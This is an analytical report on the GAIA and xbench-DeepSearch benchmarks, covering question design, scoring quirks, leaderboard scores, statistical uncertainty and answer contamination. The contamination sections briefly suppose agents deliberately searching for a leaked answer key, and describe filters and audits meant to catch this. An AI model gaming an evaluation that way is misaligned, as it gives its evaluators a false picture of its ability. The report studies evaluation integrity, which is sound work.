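An agent could easily pick Bean instead, because Bean is the subject of the photograph. NASA selected Bean a year after Conrad, in a different group, so this mistake would make every later step wrong. The explanation contains enough information to avoid it, so even an agent that cannot see images has a chance of answering correctly.

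Conrad belonged to NASA Astronaut Group 2, the nine people selected in September 1962. The others were Neil Armstrong, Frank Borman, Jim Lovell, James McDivitt, Elliot See, Thomas Stafford, Ed White and John Young. The agent now needs each person's total time in space. See died in February 1966 without having flown. The question excludes astronauts who spent no time in space because otherwise the answer would be See, with zero minutes.

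White flew once, on Gemini 4, and died in the Apollo 1 fire in 1967. McDivitt, who commanded Gemini 4, flew again on Apollo 9, and the others who reached space all have longer totals than White. White's total was 4 days, 1 hour and 56 minutes, which the agent has to convert:

4 × 1,440 + 1 × 60 + 56 = 5,876 minutes

The stored answer is "White; 5876". None of these steps needs expert knowledge, but a mistake in any of them makes the final answer wrong. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and the steps are independent, it would complete ten steps without an error in about 60% of attempts (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). At 99% per step, it would do so in about 90%.

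### How the team wrote and checked the questions

Mialon and colleagues wrote some questions and gave them as examples to paid annotators from Surge AI, a company that supplies people to write and label data. They told the annotators to base each question on a reliable source, such as Wikipedia, and suggested combining several sources for the two harder levels. The answer had to be a number or a few words that would not change over time and were not already on the internet in plain text. The question also had to be one where an AI assistant would be a real help.

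The writer of each question recorded the answer, the steps, the tools and the time taken. Two other annotators then answered it independently to check that it had only one reasonable reading. A common flaw was not specifying which version of a web page the question referred to, when the versions gave different information.

The team checked 623 drafts this way. Both annotators agreed with the writer on 55% of them, one agreed on 27%, and neither agreed on 18%. A draft counted as valid if both agreed, or if one agreed and the other had made a mistake. The team kept the 68% that were valid unchanged and repaired or dropped the rest. The share of valid drafts fell with difficulty, from 75% at Level 1 to 68% at Level 2 and 47% at Level 3. Since 68% of 623 is about 424, the final set of 466 probably includes about 40 repaired questions.

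Each question took about two hours of annotators' time to write, check and repair. At that rate, an entirely new GAIA would take roughly 930 hours, a modest amount of work for a company that trains large models.

The team acknowledges that the checks did not remove all ambiguity. One question in the validation set describes a passenger who has gone the wrong way on the Washington Metro, and asks how many stations away the right destination is. The OWL system identified both stations and the right line, but answered 7 because it counted only the stations in between. The stored answer is 8, which includes the destination. Most people would probably count as the question's writer did, but the system found the right facts and only misread the question. *OWL* attributes 5 of the 52 errors to ambiguous language in the questions.

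### How the scoring works

GAIA uses *exact-match scoring*. A program standardizes the format of the submitted answer and marks it right only if it then matches the stored answer, with no partial credit. No person or language model judges the answer, so marking costs almost nothing and the same answer always gets the same mark.

A standard prompt tells each system to give its final answer as a number, as few words as possible, or a comma-separated list. Numbers should have no commas or units, and text should have no articles or abbreviations, unless the question says otherwise.

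The scoring code that Hugging Face publishes has three procedures, and the form of the stored answer determines which one applies:

- **A number.** The program deletes dollar signs, percent signs and commas from the submitted answer and compares the two values. An answer of "$89,706.00" matches a stored 89706.00. The values must be equal, so a near miss counts as wrong.
- **A list.** If the stored answer contains a comma or semicolon, the program splits both answers at every comma and semicolon. They must have the same number of items in the same order, and every item must match.
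- **Other text.** The program deletes spaces and punctuation, ignores capital letters and compares what is left.

The stored answer "White; 5876" contains a semicolon, so the program treats it as a list with two items. Possible answers to the NASA question would fare as follows:

| Submitted answer | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| white;5876 | Right | Capital letters and spaces make no difference |
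| White; 5,876 | Wrong | The extra comma produces three items: "White", "5" and "876" |
| White; 5876 minutes | Wrong | The program cannot convert "5876 minutes" to a number |
| Ed White; 5876 | Wrong | "Ed White" does not match "White" |

The last three contain the right astronaut and the right number and fail only on format. In the 2023 paper, the question included an instruction to use commas as thousands separators, but a system that followed it would have lost the point under the published code. The 2024 version of the paper omits that instruction.

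In one real case, the question asks for a world record time in the video game *Mario Kart 8 Deluxe*, with the seconds rounded to the nearest hundredth, but its example of the format has three decimal places. The OWL system found the record, 1:41.614, and rounded it to 1:41.61 as the wording required. The stored answer is 1:41.614, so the system got no credit.

The clean-up rules can also be too generous. In *Mistake in gaia's scoring function*, amedhat pointed out that one validation question gives a string of letters and asks for the sentence they form, "The seagull glided peacefully to my chair." The solver has to work out where the spaces go, but the scoring program ignores spaces, so a system that copies the letters unchanged gets full marks. The GAIA team first replied that the rule caused no problem, then conceded the point when amedhat identified the question. The published code still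 deletes spaces.

Such mistakes seem to be rare. *OWL* counts only 2 format errors among the 52, and the seagull problem affects only one known question. These mistakes matter mainly when two systems score within a point of each other.

GAIA gives no credit for either a wrong answer or an admission of failure. Mialon and colleagues asked GPT-4, without web access, where a Russian entomologist's Vietnamese specimens had ended up. It replied that it could not look this up and got no credit. An invented city would have scored the same, though it would be much worse for a person relying on the answer.

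### The first results

Mialon and colleagues compared people against four AI setups and an ordinary search engine. In the last four rows of the table below, the overall score is the average of the level scores, weighted by the number of questions at each level.

| Percentage correct | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 93.9 | 91.8 | 87.3 | 92 |
| GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins | 30.3 | 9.7 | 0 | 15 |
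| GPT-4 Turbo, no tools | 13.0 | 5.5 | 0 | 7 |
| AutoGPT, running on GPT-4 | 14.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-4, no tools | 9.1 | 2.6 | 0 | 4 |
| Search engine | 7.4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

At the end of 2023, people did far better than AI systems, none of which answered a Level 3 question. That gap has since closed on the leaderboard, where one entry from June 2026 scored 93.36%.

The 15% score for GPT-4 with plugins includes some human help. ChatGPT's plugins had no API, so the researchers typed in the questions by hand. For each question, they guessed which tools it would need, then chose either the mode for running code and reading files or up to three third-party plugins. They call the result an "oracle" estimate of what GPT-4 might do if its tools were always chosen well for it. Nobody can repeat the experiment exactly, because plugins kept changing and disappearing from the store.

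Even so, GPT-4 scored more than three times as high with the plugins as without them, and it sometimes behaved like a later deep research agent. When asked for the color of the object that hides James Bond and Pussy Galore at the end of *Goldfinger*, it searched for the object, learned that it was a parachute, and searched again for the parachute's color. It correctly answered orange and white.

AutoGPT, which chose its tools without human help, did far worse. At Level 2 it got 0.4% right, or one question in 245. It took an average of 7.6 minutes on a Level 1 question and 11.7 on a Level 2 question, slightly longer than people did. Mialon and colleagues describe its results as disappointing even at Level 1 compared with GPT-4 alone, but it scored higher there in their own figures, at 14.4% against 9.1%. They suspected that its poor results were partly due to the way it used GPT-4.

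GPT-4 without tools got some browsing questions right by combining facts it had memorized in training, so a correct GAIA answer does not always mean that the system did any research.

To test the search engine, the researchers entered each question and checked whether the first page of results was enough to work out the answer. It was enough for 7.4% of Level 1 questions and for no questions at the other levels. This supports the claim that the answers were not readily available on the web, though a person would normally rephrase the query and open some pages. The annotators did both, and their scores show how much this helps.

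### Where the human figure comes from

Mialon and colleagues calculated the human score as the share of correct answers among all attempts at the valid questions by the two annotators who checked each draft. The annotators averaged 6.8 minutes on Level 1 questions, 10.5 on Level 2 and 17.7 on Level 3.

This method favors a high human score. A draft could be valid only if at least one of its two annotators matched the writer's answer, so the score could not fall below 50%. The calculation excluded any draft that neither annotator matched, whether it was badly worded or just hard. Over all 623 drafts, the annotators matched the writer's answer in about 68% of attempts.

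The 92% is still a reasonable estimate of how well people do on clearly worded questions, since many of the mismatches came from flawed drafts. It is probably least reliable for Level 3, where more than half of the drafts failed the check. The people who wrote and checked the questions were also not representative of the public. All of them lived in the United States and were paid for the work, and according to the paper, 26% had a master's degree and 17% a PhD.

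### Resistance to gaming

Mialon and colleagues claim that GAIA is harder to game than most benchmarks. A system can get about 25% on a multiple-choice exam with four options by guessing, but it has almost no chance of guessing a GAIA answer such as "White; 5876". The questions are too varied for one trick to work on many of them. The question writers also made sure that no web page stated the answer in plain text, so a system should not have been able to memorize it in training. Anyone who suspects cheating can read the system's trace and see whether the steps lead to the answer.

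The argument about guessing is sound, but the rest depends on circumstances that can change. Anyone can post the answers online, and the validation answers are public by design, so contamination became a concern soon after the release. Hugging Face's *GAIA dataset* page now requires users to accept conditions before downloading the files, and includes a request not to repost the questions where web crawlers can find them.

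Traces can also be read only if they are submitted. Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard* requires an answer to each question, but the trace is optional and does not affect the score. Mialon and colleagues accepted that a system might memorize answers despite these precautions, and their remedy was to write new questions.

### Limits that the GAIA team acknowledged

GAIA does not grade the steps that lead to an answer, so a lucky guess gets the same credit as careful work. Mialon and colleagues explain that a question may have many good ways to reach its answer, and there is no simple way to grade them all. They suggest that people or language models could grade the steps in the future, using the stored answer as a guide.

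All the questions are in standard English, and many rely on English web pages. The paper notes that about 80% of the world's people do not speak English and that about half of the web is in other languages. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how well an assistant would serve someone researching Brazilian labor law in Portuguese.

GAIA also gets worse as web pages change or vanish. The question writers tried to prevent this by choosing stable sources and adding dates such as "as of August 2023." A date keeps the stored answer correct, but the agent may then need an old copy of the page. The OWL system had tools for searching archived pages and earlier versions of Wikipedia articles, and it found the *Mario Kart* record in an archived copy from May 2023. An agent without such tools may fail even if it reasons well.

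Mialon and colleagues suggested replacing broken questions and adding new ones every year. Hugging Face updated the files in October 2025, but only to change their format. The instructions on the dataset page still load a set of questions labeled 2023.

The dates are one reason the questions sound unnatural. Few people would ask about astronauts "as of August 2023" or specify a semicolon as a separator, but every detail is there to ensure that only one answer is correct. People who use deep research products often leave out details that matter. GAIA does not test whether a system notices such omissions, because its questions already include the necessary details.

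No GAIA question asks for a report, a recommendation, a comparison of conflicting evidence or a list of sources. The request for a commuter bike under $1,500 could not be a GAIA question, because several bikes might be good answers. A question writer would have to turn it into something like the weight in pounds that a manufacturer's page gave for one model on a certain date. That fact is useful for the report, but it is one of dozens and doesn't tell the buyer which bike to choose.

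Mialon and colleagues acknowledged this difference. They noted that a real user would ask a less specific question, and that a useful assistant would respond by citing its sources or by relying on the most trustworthy one. They considered both hard to evaluate factually and left them for future work.

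## GAIA scores since 2023 and how far they can be trusted

The best published GAIA score rose from 15% in November 2023 to 93.36% in June 2026, slightly above the 92% that people scored. Most of that rise is real progress, because neither leaked answers nor favorable scoring comes close to explaining a 78-point gain. The smaller gaps between systems are much less certain, because developers used different sets of questions, different numbers of attempts and different protection against leaked answers.

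### From 15% to 93%

At the start of 2025, the best score was 63.64%. OpenAI quoted that figure in its February announcement of deep research without naming the system. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025), a technical report on an agent from the Chinese retailer Jingdong, lists the same score at each GAIA level for h2oGPTe, an agent running on Claude 3.5.

OpenAI reported that its own product answered 67.36% of questions correctly in a single attempt (*pass@1*) and 72.57% when it attempted each question 64 times and its most common answer counted (*cons@64*).

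A month later the startup behind Manus announced the best results so far at all three levels. Manus (2025) states that it ran the agent in its standard mode and copied its rivals' figures from OpenAI's announcement. *Is the New Manus AI Agent Better Than OpenAI's?* (Johnivan, 2025) gives the scores as 86.5% at Level 1, 70.1% at Level 2 and 57.7% at Level 3. The Level 1 score has since circulated as an overall score. For example, Steel.dev's *Leaderboard*, which collects benchmark results, lists Manus alongside systems that scored 86.5% on the whole test. Weighted by the number of questions at each level, Manus's overall score is about 73.4%. Manus compared itself only with OpenAI's single-attempt scores. Against OpenAI's consensus scores, it led at Level 1 but trailed at Levels 2 and 3.

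| Percentage correct | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h2oGPTe, before February 2025 | 67.92 | 67.44 | 42.31 | 63.64 |
| OpenAI deep research, one attempt, February 2025 | 74.29 | 69.06 | 47.6 | 67.36 |
| OpenAI deep research, consensus of 64 | 78.66 | 73.21 | 58.03 | 72.57 |
| Manus, March 2025 | 86.5 | 70.1 | 57.7 | about 73.4 |
| JoyAgent, October 2025 | 86.8 | 77.9 | 42.3 | 75.2 |
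| CustomGPT.ai, June 2026 | 97.85 | 91.82 | 89.80 | 93.36 |

By April 2026, the top scores in the official ranking had reached around 90%. Steel.dev then listed 18 official entries between 86.71% and 92.36%, nearly all of which combined models from several companies. Alibaba Cloud's entry, which tied for the lead, used six model families: Qwen, Claude, GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi. These scores measure a scaffold and all its models together, so they don't show how good any one model is.

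The 93.36% entry dates from June 3, 2026 and belongs to CustomGPT.ai, a company that sells AI agents to businesses. It got 281 of 301 questions right. Hugging Face lists four models for it: Nemotron-ToolOrchestrator-8B, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Qwen2.5-Math-72B. The company's account, *CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* (2026), names a different mix, with Claude for reasoning, Gemini for images and OpenAI models where useful, so it is not entirely clear which system produced the highest score on record. The Level 3 results also differ. The leaderboard gives 87.76%, or 43 of 49 questions, while the company gives 44, the only count consistent with the total of 281. The entry still led the ranking in late July 2026, and no higher official score seems to have followed.

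CustomGPT.ai did not train its own model. It said the project cost about $30,000 over five months, including $7,000 to run the models. Most of the work went into checking every step and preparing for failures. For example, the system has seven layers of fallback methods for fetching a web page.

### Which questions the scores cover

GAIA's validation set, with public answers, now has 165 questions, and its test set, with private answers, has 301. OpenAI did not state which set it used, but its figures make this fairly clear. The validation set has 53, 86 and 26 questions at the three levels, so the single-attempt scores combine as

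(53 × 74.29 + 86 × 69.06 + 26 × 47.6) / 165 = 67.36

which is exactly the published figure. The test set's 93, 159 and 49 questions would give 67.18. The consensus score and the earlier best of 63.64% also fit only the validation set. OpenAI's launch scores therefore almost certainly come from questions whose answers anyone can download, while the June 2026 score comes from the private set.

Jingdong's team reported that JoyAgent scored 75.2% on GAIA's validation set and 67.1% on its test set. The two sets have almost the same mix of difficulty levels, so the mix doesn't make the test set harder. Some of the drop may be chance. Some probably comes from tuning, because the team compared several models, search engines and arrangements of agents on the validation questions and reported the best combination, which partly fits the system to those questions. Leaked answers could also have raised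 the validation score. These causes can't be separated using the two scores alone.

Hugging Face has since closed its ranking for the validation set because "it was no longer informative." Developers still publish validation scores, since they can grade these themselves. Independent reruns on the same questions have scored lower than many developers' figures. The best score in Princeton's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) was 64.8%.

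Many academic papers, such as *MCP-Flow* (2025), a paper on teaching models to use outside tools, use a subset of 103 text-only validation questions. Scores on this subset are not comparable with scores on the full set, because an agent needs no tools for images, audio or attached files and a smaller share of the questions is at Level 3.

The comparison table in *JoyAgent-JDGenie* nevertheless lists both kinds of score without distinguishing them. It gives an agent called WebThinker 56.4%, 50.0% and 16.7% at the three levels and 48.5% overall. Those numbers fit 22 of 39, 26 of 52 and 2 of 12 questions, or 50 of 103. The OWL system's 69.1% fits 114 of 165. A reader would conclude that OWL leads by 21 points on the same test, but the two systems were tested on different sets of questions.

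### One attempt, several attempts and the best run

Language models choose their words partly at random, and search results change, so an agent may answer a question correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday. *Pass@N* is the share of questions that a system answers correctly at least once in N attempts. If every attempt succeeded with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, the score would be

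pass@N = 1 − (1 − *p*)^N

For a system that is right 65% of the time, pass@3 would be 1 − 0.35³, or about 96%. A mediocre agent would look nearly perfect. Real systems gain much less, as the figures collected in *JoyAgent-JDGenie* show when set against the formula:

| Percentage correct | Pass@1 | Pass@3 by the formula | Pass@3 reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebDancer-32B | 51.5 | 88.6 | 64.1 |
| WebShaper-32B | 53.3 | 89.8 | 61.2 |
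| OAgent | 66.7 | 96.3 | 73.9 |
| MiroFlow | 74.5 | 98.3 | 82.4 |
| JoyAgent | 75.2 | 98.5 | 82.4 |

The formula fails because an agent answers some questions correctly almost every time and others almost never, and retrying the latter barely helps. For instance, JoyAgent would get its two scores if it always answered 65.6% of the questions correctly, never answered 15.2% correctly, and had an even chance on each of the remaining 19.2%. With one attempt, it would score 65.6 + 9.6 = 75.2%. With three, it would answer seven eighths of the even-chance questions correctly at least once, for a total of 82.4%. Its score could not exceed 84.8% with any number of attempts.

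Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, measured this unevenness. They ran GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, with web search on 27 Level 1 questions, and it got 17 right (63%) in a single run. They then repeated every question and estimated a separate success rate for each one. If the prior guess about a question's success rate is a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, then after *r* correct answers in *n* attempts the updated distribution is a Beta with parameters α + *r* and β + *n* − *r*. With a flat prior (α = β = 1) and eight correct answers in ten attempts, the mean of the updated distribution is 9/12, or 75%.

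The success rate averaged about 54% over the 27 questions, and the single run's 63% fell outside the range that the repeated runs supported. Only about 6 questions had a success rate above 90%, and the agent almost never answered at least one correctly. For someone who needs a dependable answer, 6 of 27 is more useful than 63%, and pass@1 doesn't show it.

Pass@N also overstates what users get because it counts a question as solved if any attempt was right. A user who gets three different answers has to choose one without the stored answer to check them against.

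A consensus score avoids this problem, because the software picks the most common answer without knowing whether it is right. This is a legitimate way to build a system, but it takes much longer. OpenAI said a deep research run takes 5 to 30 minutes, so 64 runs would take between 5 and 32 hours of agent time per question. A customer who ran deep research once per question was using the system that scored 67.36%.

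One attempt by a system can include runs by several agents. JoyAgent scored 75.2% by running two kinds of agent on each question and having another model compare their work and choose the answer. Its best single agent scored 71.5%.

The startup Leni, which sells an AI business analyst, has been unusually open about how these choices changed its score. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) retracts the company's earlier claim of 77.6% on the validation set, after a regrade of all 803 stored runs showed that the figure mixed scoring rules. The Level 1 score took the best of three attempts at each question, the Level 2 score came from a single attempt, and the Level 3 score drew on more than one round of testing. Leni scored 75.2% with one attempt throughout, and 83.0% when a question counted as solved if any stored run was right.

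Leni's total score was more stable than its results on individual questions. Four complete runs on the 53 Level 1 questions gave 44, 43, 43 and 43 correct, but five questions changed from right to wrong or the reverse even between the two most similar runs.

The official leaderboard also pushes scores up because, as Hugging Face explains, it shows only the best run. If a system had an even chance on 19.2% of the 301 test questions (about 58) and always got the same result on the others, its total would vary between runs with a standard deviation of √(58 × 0.25) ≈ 3.8 questions, or 1.3 points. On average, the best of five runs would be about 1.5 points above the system's typical score, and the best of twenty about 2.4 points above.

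Repeated submissions can raise scores further. Each one gives the developers a total score based on the private answers, so they can keep the changes that helped. Steel.dev lists four versions of the JoinAI agent, which scored 86.71%, 89.04%, 90.03% and 90.7%, and the June 2026 leader is labeled v22. Some of these gains surely reflect better software. Others may reflect adjustment to the 301 questions in this particular test, and only new questions could distinguish the two.

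### How much of a score is chance

Suppose the questions in a benchmark are a random sample from a large pool of similar questions. A system that would get a share *p* of the whole pool right will score a little above or below *p* on the sample. The standard error, which measures the typical size of that deviation for *n* questions, is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

About 95% of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. At a true score of 75%, with 165 questions, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 165) = 0.034, and the margin is 6.6 points either way. For the three sizes of question set in common use, the margins are:

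| True score | 103 questions | 165 questions | 300 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | ±9.2 points | ±7.3 | ±5.4 |
| 75% | ±8.4 | ±6.6 | ±4.9 |
| 90% | ±5.8 | ±4.6 | ±3.4 |

Most launch claims in 2025 rested on gaps smaller than this. OpenAI's single-attempt score was 3.7 points above the previous best, on 165 questions. Manus led OpenAI at Level 2 by one point, which is less than one question out of 86. Dastidar gives Leni's 75.2% a range of 68.0% to 81.1% and concludes that the score can't be told apart from those of Manus and Genspark, another commercial agent. Leni's 7.8-point lead over OpenAI's deep research was not statistically significant either.

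The margins in the table apply to one system at a time. Comparing two systems question by question is more precise, because both answered the same selection of questions, but it still can't reliably separate the top of the leaderboard. The leader got 281 questions right, and the two entries tied behind it in April got 278. The strongest evidence for the leader would be if it got every question right that a rival did, plus three more. Even then, if the two systems were equally good, all three of those questions would favor the same system a quarter of the time. Two systems normally differ on many more questions, in both directions, which would make a net lead of three even weaker evidence.

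The formula accounts only for chance, which can raise or lower a score. Leaked answers and choosing the best run usually raise it, and a larger question set wouldn't remove either effect.

### Answers in the training data and on the web

A model may have learned a benchmark's questions and answers from its training data, or an agent may come across them while searching the web during the test. The longer an agent searches, the more likely this second kind of contamination becomes.

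Mialon and colleagues had foreseen that GAIA's answers might end up in training data. In February 2025, OpenAI reported in a footnote that the answers were "widely leaked online" and that it had blocked several websites during its own test, but it did not list them. Other developers may have blocked more sites, fewer or none, which is another reason not to treat small score differences as differences in skill.

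Developers have tried to rule out leakage through training by comparing their training questions with GAIA's. *WebAggregator* (2025), which presents a set of models trained for deep research, sampled 100,000 pairs of one training question and one GAIA question and measured how similar they were. For reference, it also measured paraphrases of GAIA's questions written by a language model, which were clearly similar to the originals, while the training questions were not. This is good evidence that the training set was not an imitation of GAIA, but weaker evidence that it contained no copies. If there were 10,000 training questions and 165 from GAIA, there would be 1.65 million possible pairs, and a random sample of 100,000 would miss a single copied question 94% of the time. The check also doesn't cover the data used to train the underlying model beforehand.

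Copies of benchmark questions can also get into training data by accident. Leni trains its small specialist models on records of how customers use its product. When Dastidar compared 30,104 of those messages with the benchmark questions, four matched almost word for word, and two of the matched questions came from GAIA. Staff had typed in the questions while trying out the product. The company says it excludes test accounts from its training data.

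For contamination during the test, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguish three degrees:

- **Benchmark metadata leakage.** A search returns addresses that belong to a benchmark or a question bank, such as a dataset page, although the agent has not opened them yet.
- **Question-context leakage.** A page that the agent opens contains the wording of the question or the passage it came from, without the answer.
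- **Explicit answer leakage.** The page contains both the question and the answer.

They detected the first by matching web addresses against a list of patterns, the second by measuring the longest stretch of text a page shared with the question, and the third by having a language model read the page. On one benchmark, where people had labeled every case, the language model check found 83.3% of the answer leaks with no false alarms.

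Wang and colleagues applied these checks mainly to Tongyi DeepResearch, on six sets of medical questions. In MedMCQA, an older set of medical entrance exam questions, the agent opened a page containing the answer for 507 of 2,089 questions (24%). Its accuracy was 97.53% on questions where it found the answer without the other overlap in wording, and 84.37% where searches had returned only suspicious web addresses. Commercial products were also exposed. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from another exam set.

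The effect on total scores was smaller, at most about 4%, because most leaks occurred on questions the agent often got right anyway. For example, if a leak adds 13 points on a quarter of the questions, the total rises by about 3 points. Wang and colleagues also assume that leaked and unleaked questions are equally difficult, which may not be true. Medical exam questions appear on many study websites, unlike GAIA questions, so the 4% is only a rough guide to GAIA.

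Dastidar's audit of Leni is closer to a direct measurement. A script searched all 803 runs for the addresses of known copies of GAIA, including Hugging Face's dataset pages. It found them in 25 runs, covering 12 questions, nearly always in search results rather than as a page the agent opened. Seven of these runs counted toward the 75.2% score, and all seven were correct. Treating them as failures lowers the score to 117 of 165, or 70.9%.

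Dastidar calls 70.9% a conservative lower bound. It is conservative about the listed addresses, since an agent that only saw a link probably solved the question itself. But the script could not find copies at unlisted addresses, and Wang and colleagues criticize this kind of matching for that reason. They traced one leaked medical answer to Chegg, a homework help site.

Preventive measures have similar gaps. The software in *MCP-Flow* deletes the words "GAIA" and "HuggingFace" from every search, which stops an agent from deliberately looking for the answer key. But an honest agent, which searches for phrases from the question, can still land on a page that reprints the question.

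Such pages continue to appear in ordinary research. The paper by Kher and colleagues prints its 27 GAIA questions, a few shortened, in an appendix. All of them must come from the public validation set, since outside researchers could not grade the others, so the list covers about half of that set's 53 Level 1 questions. It includes the question about acne patients and a sentence written backward that asks for the opposite of "left." The appendix gives no answers, so it would count as question-context leakage, but it still lets an agent recognize that it is taking a test and identify which one.

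The test set is safer, but anyone can work out the answers to its questions and post them. A published log from an agent that scores 90% would be a nearly complete answer key. *CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* describes two precautions for the June 2026 entry: the company blocked its system from GAIA's datasets and required it to use live tools before submitting an answer. The second precaution does not rule out that the system found a copy of the answer while searching.

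### Passing the human score

The June 2026 system scored 97.85%, 91.82% and 89.80% at the three levels, against 93.9%, 91.8% and 87.3% for the human annotators. With 301 questions, the 95% confidence interval for its overall score runs from about 90% to 96%, so its lead over the human score of 92% could easily be due to chance. The best systems now appear to match people on GAIA. Whether they surpass them is unclear and depends partly on how the comparison is defined, because the annotators had one attempt each and the system's developers had five months.

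Mialon and colleagues suggested judging a system that solved GAIA in terms of *t-AGI*, which counts an AI as general for a time span *t* if it beats most human experts who have that long, on most tasks. People needed roughly 6 to 17 minutes per GAIA question, so solving GAIA would be evidence about tasks that take minutes. They also wrote that such a system would arguably be a "competent General AI" in a published ranking of AI abilities, one level above ChatGPT.

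GAIA scores alone can't establish either claim. t-AGI is defined by comparison with experts on most tasks, but GAIA covers only one family of tasks, and the people who set its human score were not experts in them. Even CustomGPT.ai, which had an incentive to promote its result, says its score does not mean AGI or show that its agent is better than people in general.

Mialon and colleagues also argued that solving GAIA requires full automation, because the scoring accepts no approximation. A system with a 1% error rate provides only partial automation, since a person still has to watch it. By that standard GAIA remains unsolved. The leading system got 20 of 301 questions wrong, and its score doesn't show whether it gave any warning on those 20. A user who can't tell which answers are wrong has to check all of them. Even a careful system may be unable to get a perfect score, because some validation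 questions have ambiguous wording or a flawed stored answer, and the test set may have similar flaws.

The score does show considerable progress since 2023, when no AI system answered a single Level 3 question. If a question takes ten independent steps, getting 92% of such questions right requires each step to succeed about 99.2% of the time. Agents can also recover from mistakes by checking their work, so the actual per-step rate may be lower, but the compounding of small errors that made AutoGPT fail is largely no longer an obstacle on tasks of this length. A long research report requires the same reliability, but the agent must also decide what to find and which version of a page to trust, whereas GAIA's questions specify both.

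### Gaia2

Meta, whose researchers helped write GAIA, has published a successor that removes some of this help. According to Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard*, the new benchmark runs asynchronously, meaning that the world of the task keeps changing while the agent works. It tests seven abilities:

- carrying out instructions in several steps
- searching
- handling unclear requests
- adapting to changes
- meeting deadlines
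- coping with irrelevant information and broken tools
- working with other agents

The total is the unweighted average of the seven scores. OpenAI's GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting led with 42.1%, scoring 79.6% on search, 51.9% on unclear requests, 17.9% on work with other agents and 0% on timing. Meta submitted all the listed results itself in September 2025, so they don't reflect the models of late 2026.

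Gaia2 also reports scores better than GAIA does. Each listed result comes from three runs and has an error margin for every ability, and the traces are public, whereas on GAIA they are optional. But the scores are self-reported. Under the submission instructions, developers run a validation set on their own computers, much as they did for the GAIA ranking that Hugging Face closed.

For deep research, the most relevant category that Gaia2 adds to GAIA is unclear requests. But Gaia2 tests general assistants, and most of its other categories concern carrying out tasks in a changing environment. It doesn't require a cited report either.

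## xbench-DeepSearch: a Chinese-web benchmark meant to be renewed

xbench-DeepSearch has 100 questions in Chinese, each with one short answer that an agent has to find on the Chinese web. It comes from HongShan (HSG), a venture capital firm that used to be the Chinese arm of Sequoia Capital. Its makers promised from the start to release new questions every quarter. Mialon and colleagues wanted GAIA to get new questions every year, but it still uses the set from 2023. TMTPost's *Sequoia China Launches xBench, a New AI Benchmarking Tool* (2025) reported the launch on May 26, 2025, along with a research paper and rankings of major AI products.

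### An investor's test of its own market

HSG had already used xbench internally for more than two years. According to HSG's *Introducing xbench*, the firm began its first private question set in March 2023, with simple chat and logic questions such as "What is the square root of a banana?" Over 18 months, the scores of mainstream models rose from 20–30% to 90–100%. The set was then *saturated*, meaning almost every model got almost everything right, so the scores no longer distinguished between them.

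In October 2024, HSG replaced all the questions on which models had reached perfect scores. The new ones required harder reasoning and basic tool use. One asked whether a long nesting of odd and even functions was odd, even or neither, and another asked for numbered text files to be merged in order. Models saturated this set in about six months.

HSG began a third set of questions in March 2025 and then paused. The firm doubted that ever harder questions measured anything of economic value, since some difficult tasks have little value and some valuable tasks are not academic puzzles. It also could no longer track progress over time, because each new set of questions coincided with new versions of the models.

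The public version of xbench therefore has two tracks. One tests general abilities and includes DeepSearch, and the other uses tasks from particular professions, starting with recruitment and marketing. HSG's *Real-World Benchmarks for AI Agents* explains that DeepSearch scores were rising so fast that the firm thought agents might soon manage professional work, so it built the second track to find out. HSG thus treats a high DeepSearch score as a reason to test an agent on real work, not as proof that the agent can do it.

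HSG invests in startups, and xbench ranks startups' products. A high rank can help a company raise money and increase the value of shares an investor already owns. HSG calls itself "an independent third party" and promises fair tests with reproducible results. It does not say in its launch post whether it owns part of any company it ranks. The research paper, *xbench* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025), lists 18 universities as affiliations but not HSG, although one of its two contact addresses is at hongshan.com.

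HSG's strongest safeguard against bias is publishing the questions and scoring code, which lets anyone rerun the test on a model that is still available. Its disclosure policy is a weaker safeguard, because developers can ask HSG to test a product on its latest questions, including confidential ones, and then decide whether anyone else sees the results. A company with a poor score has good reason to keep it private, so rankings could leave out weak products even if HSG favors nobody.

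### The questions

SimpleQA's short factual questions test fact retrieval but require little planning, while the expert academic questions in Humanity's Last Exam test reasoning but show little about searching. To fill this gap, HSG designed DeepSearch so that an agent has to plan, search, reason and summarize. People wrote all the questions and cross-checked them to ensure that each was new and correct and had only one possible answer. HSG tailored the questions to the Chinese internet, partly to avoid depending on any single source.

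*ReThinker* (2026) presents a scaffold that drafts five answers to every question and then picks one. The paper also sorts the 100 questions by subject. The last column below shows how many the scaffold answered correctly when it ran on Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

| Subject | Questions | Examples of topics | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment and media | 31 | Variety shows, games, videos on the Chinese site Bilibili | 26 |
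| Geography and transportation | 13 | Subway systems, railway schedules | 12 |
| Business and finance | 12 | Stock exchanges, the founders of Alibaba | 10 |
| Humanities and social sciences | 11 | Classical literature, Tang dynasty contracts | 11 |
| Education and academia | 9 | Conservatory grading, conference papers | 9 |
| Technology and engineering | 8 | Drones, computer hardware | 8 |
| Sports | 7 | Esports, Olympic swimming records | 5 |
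| Current affairs and politics | 6 | Defense agreements, border geography | 6 |
| Natural sciences | 3 | Melting points of metals, traditional medicine | 3 |

Nearly a third of the questions concern entertainment, and only three concern natural science. A high score is better evidence that an agent can search Chinese popular culture than that it can search the scientific literature. The scores for individual subjects are based on too few questions to rank an agent's strengths.

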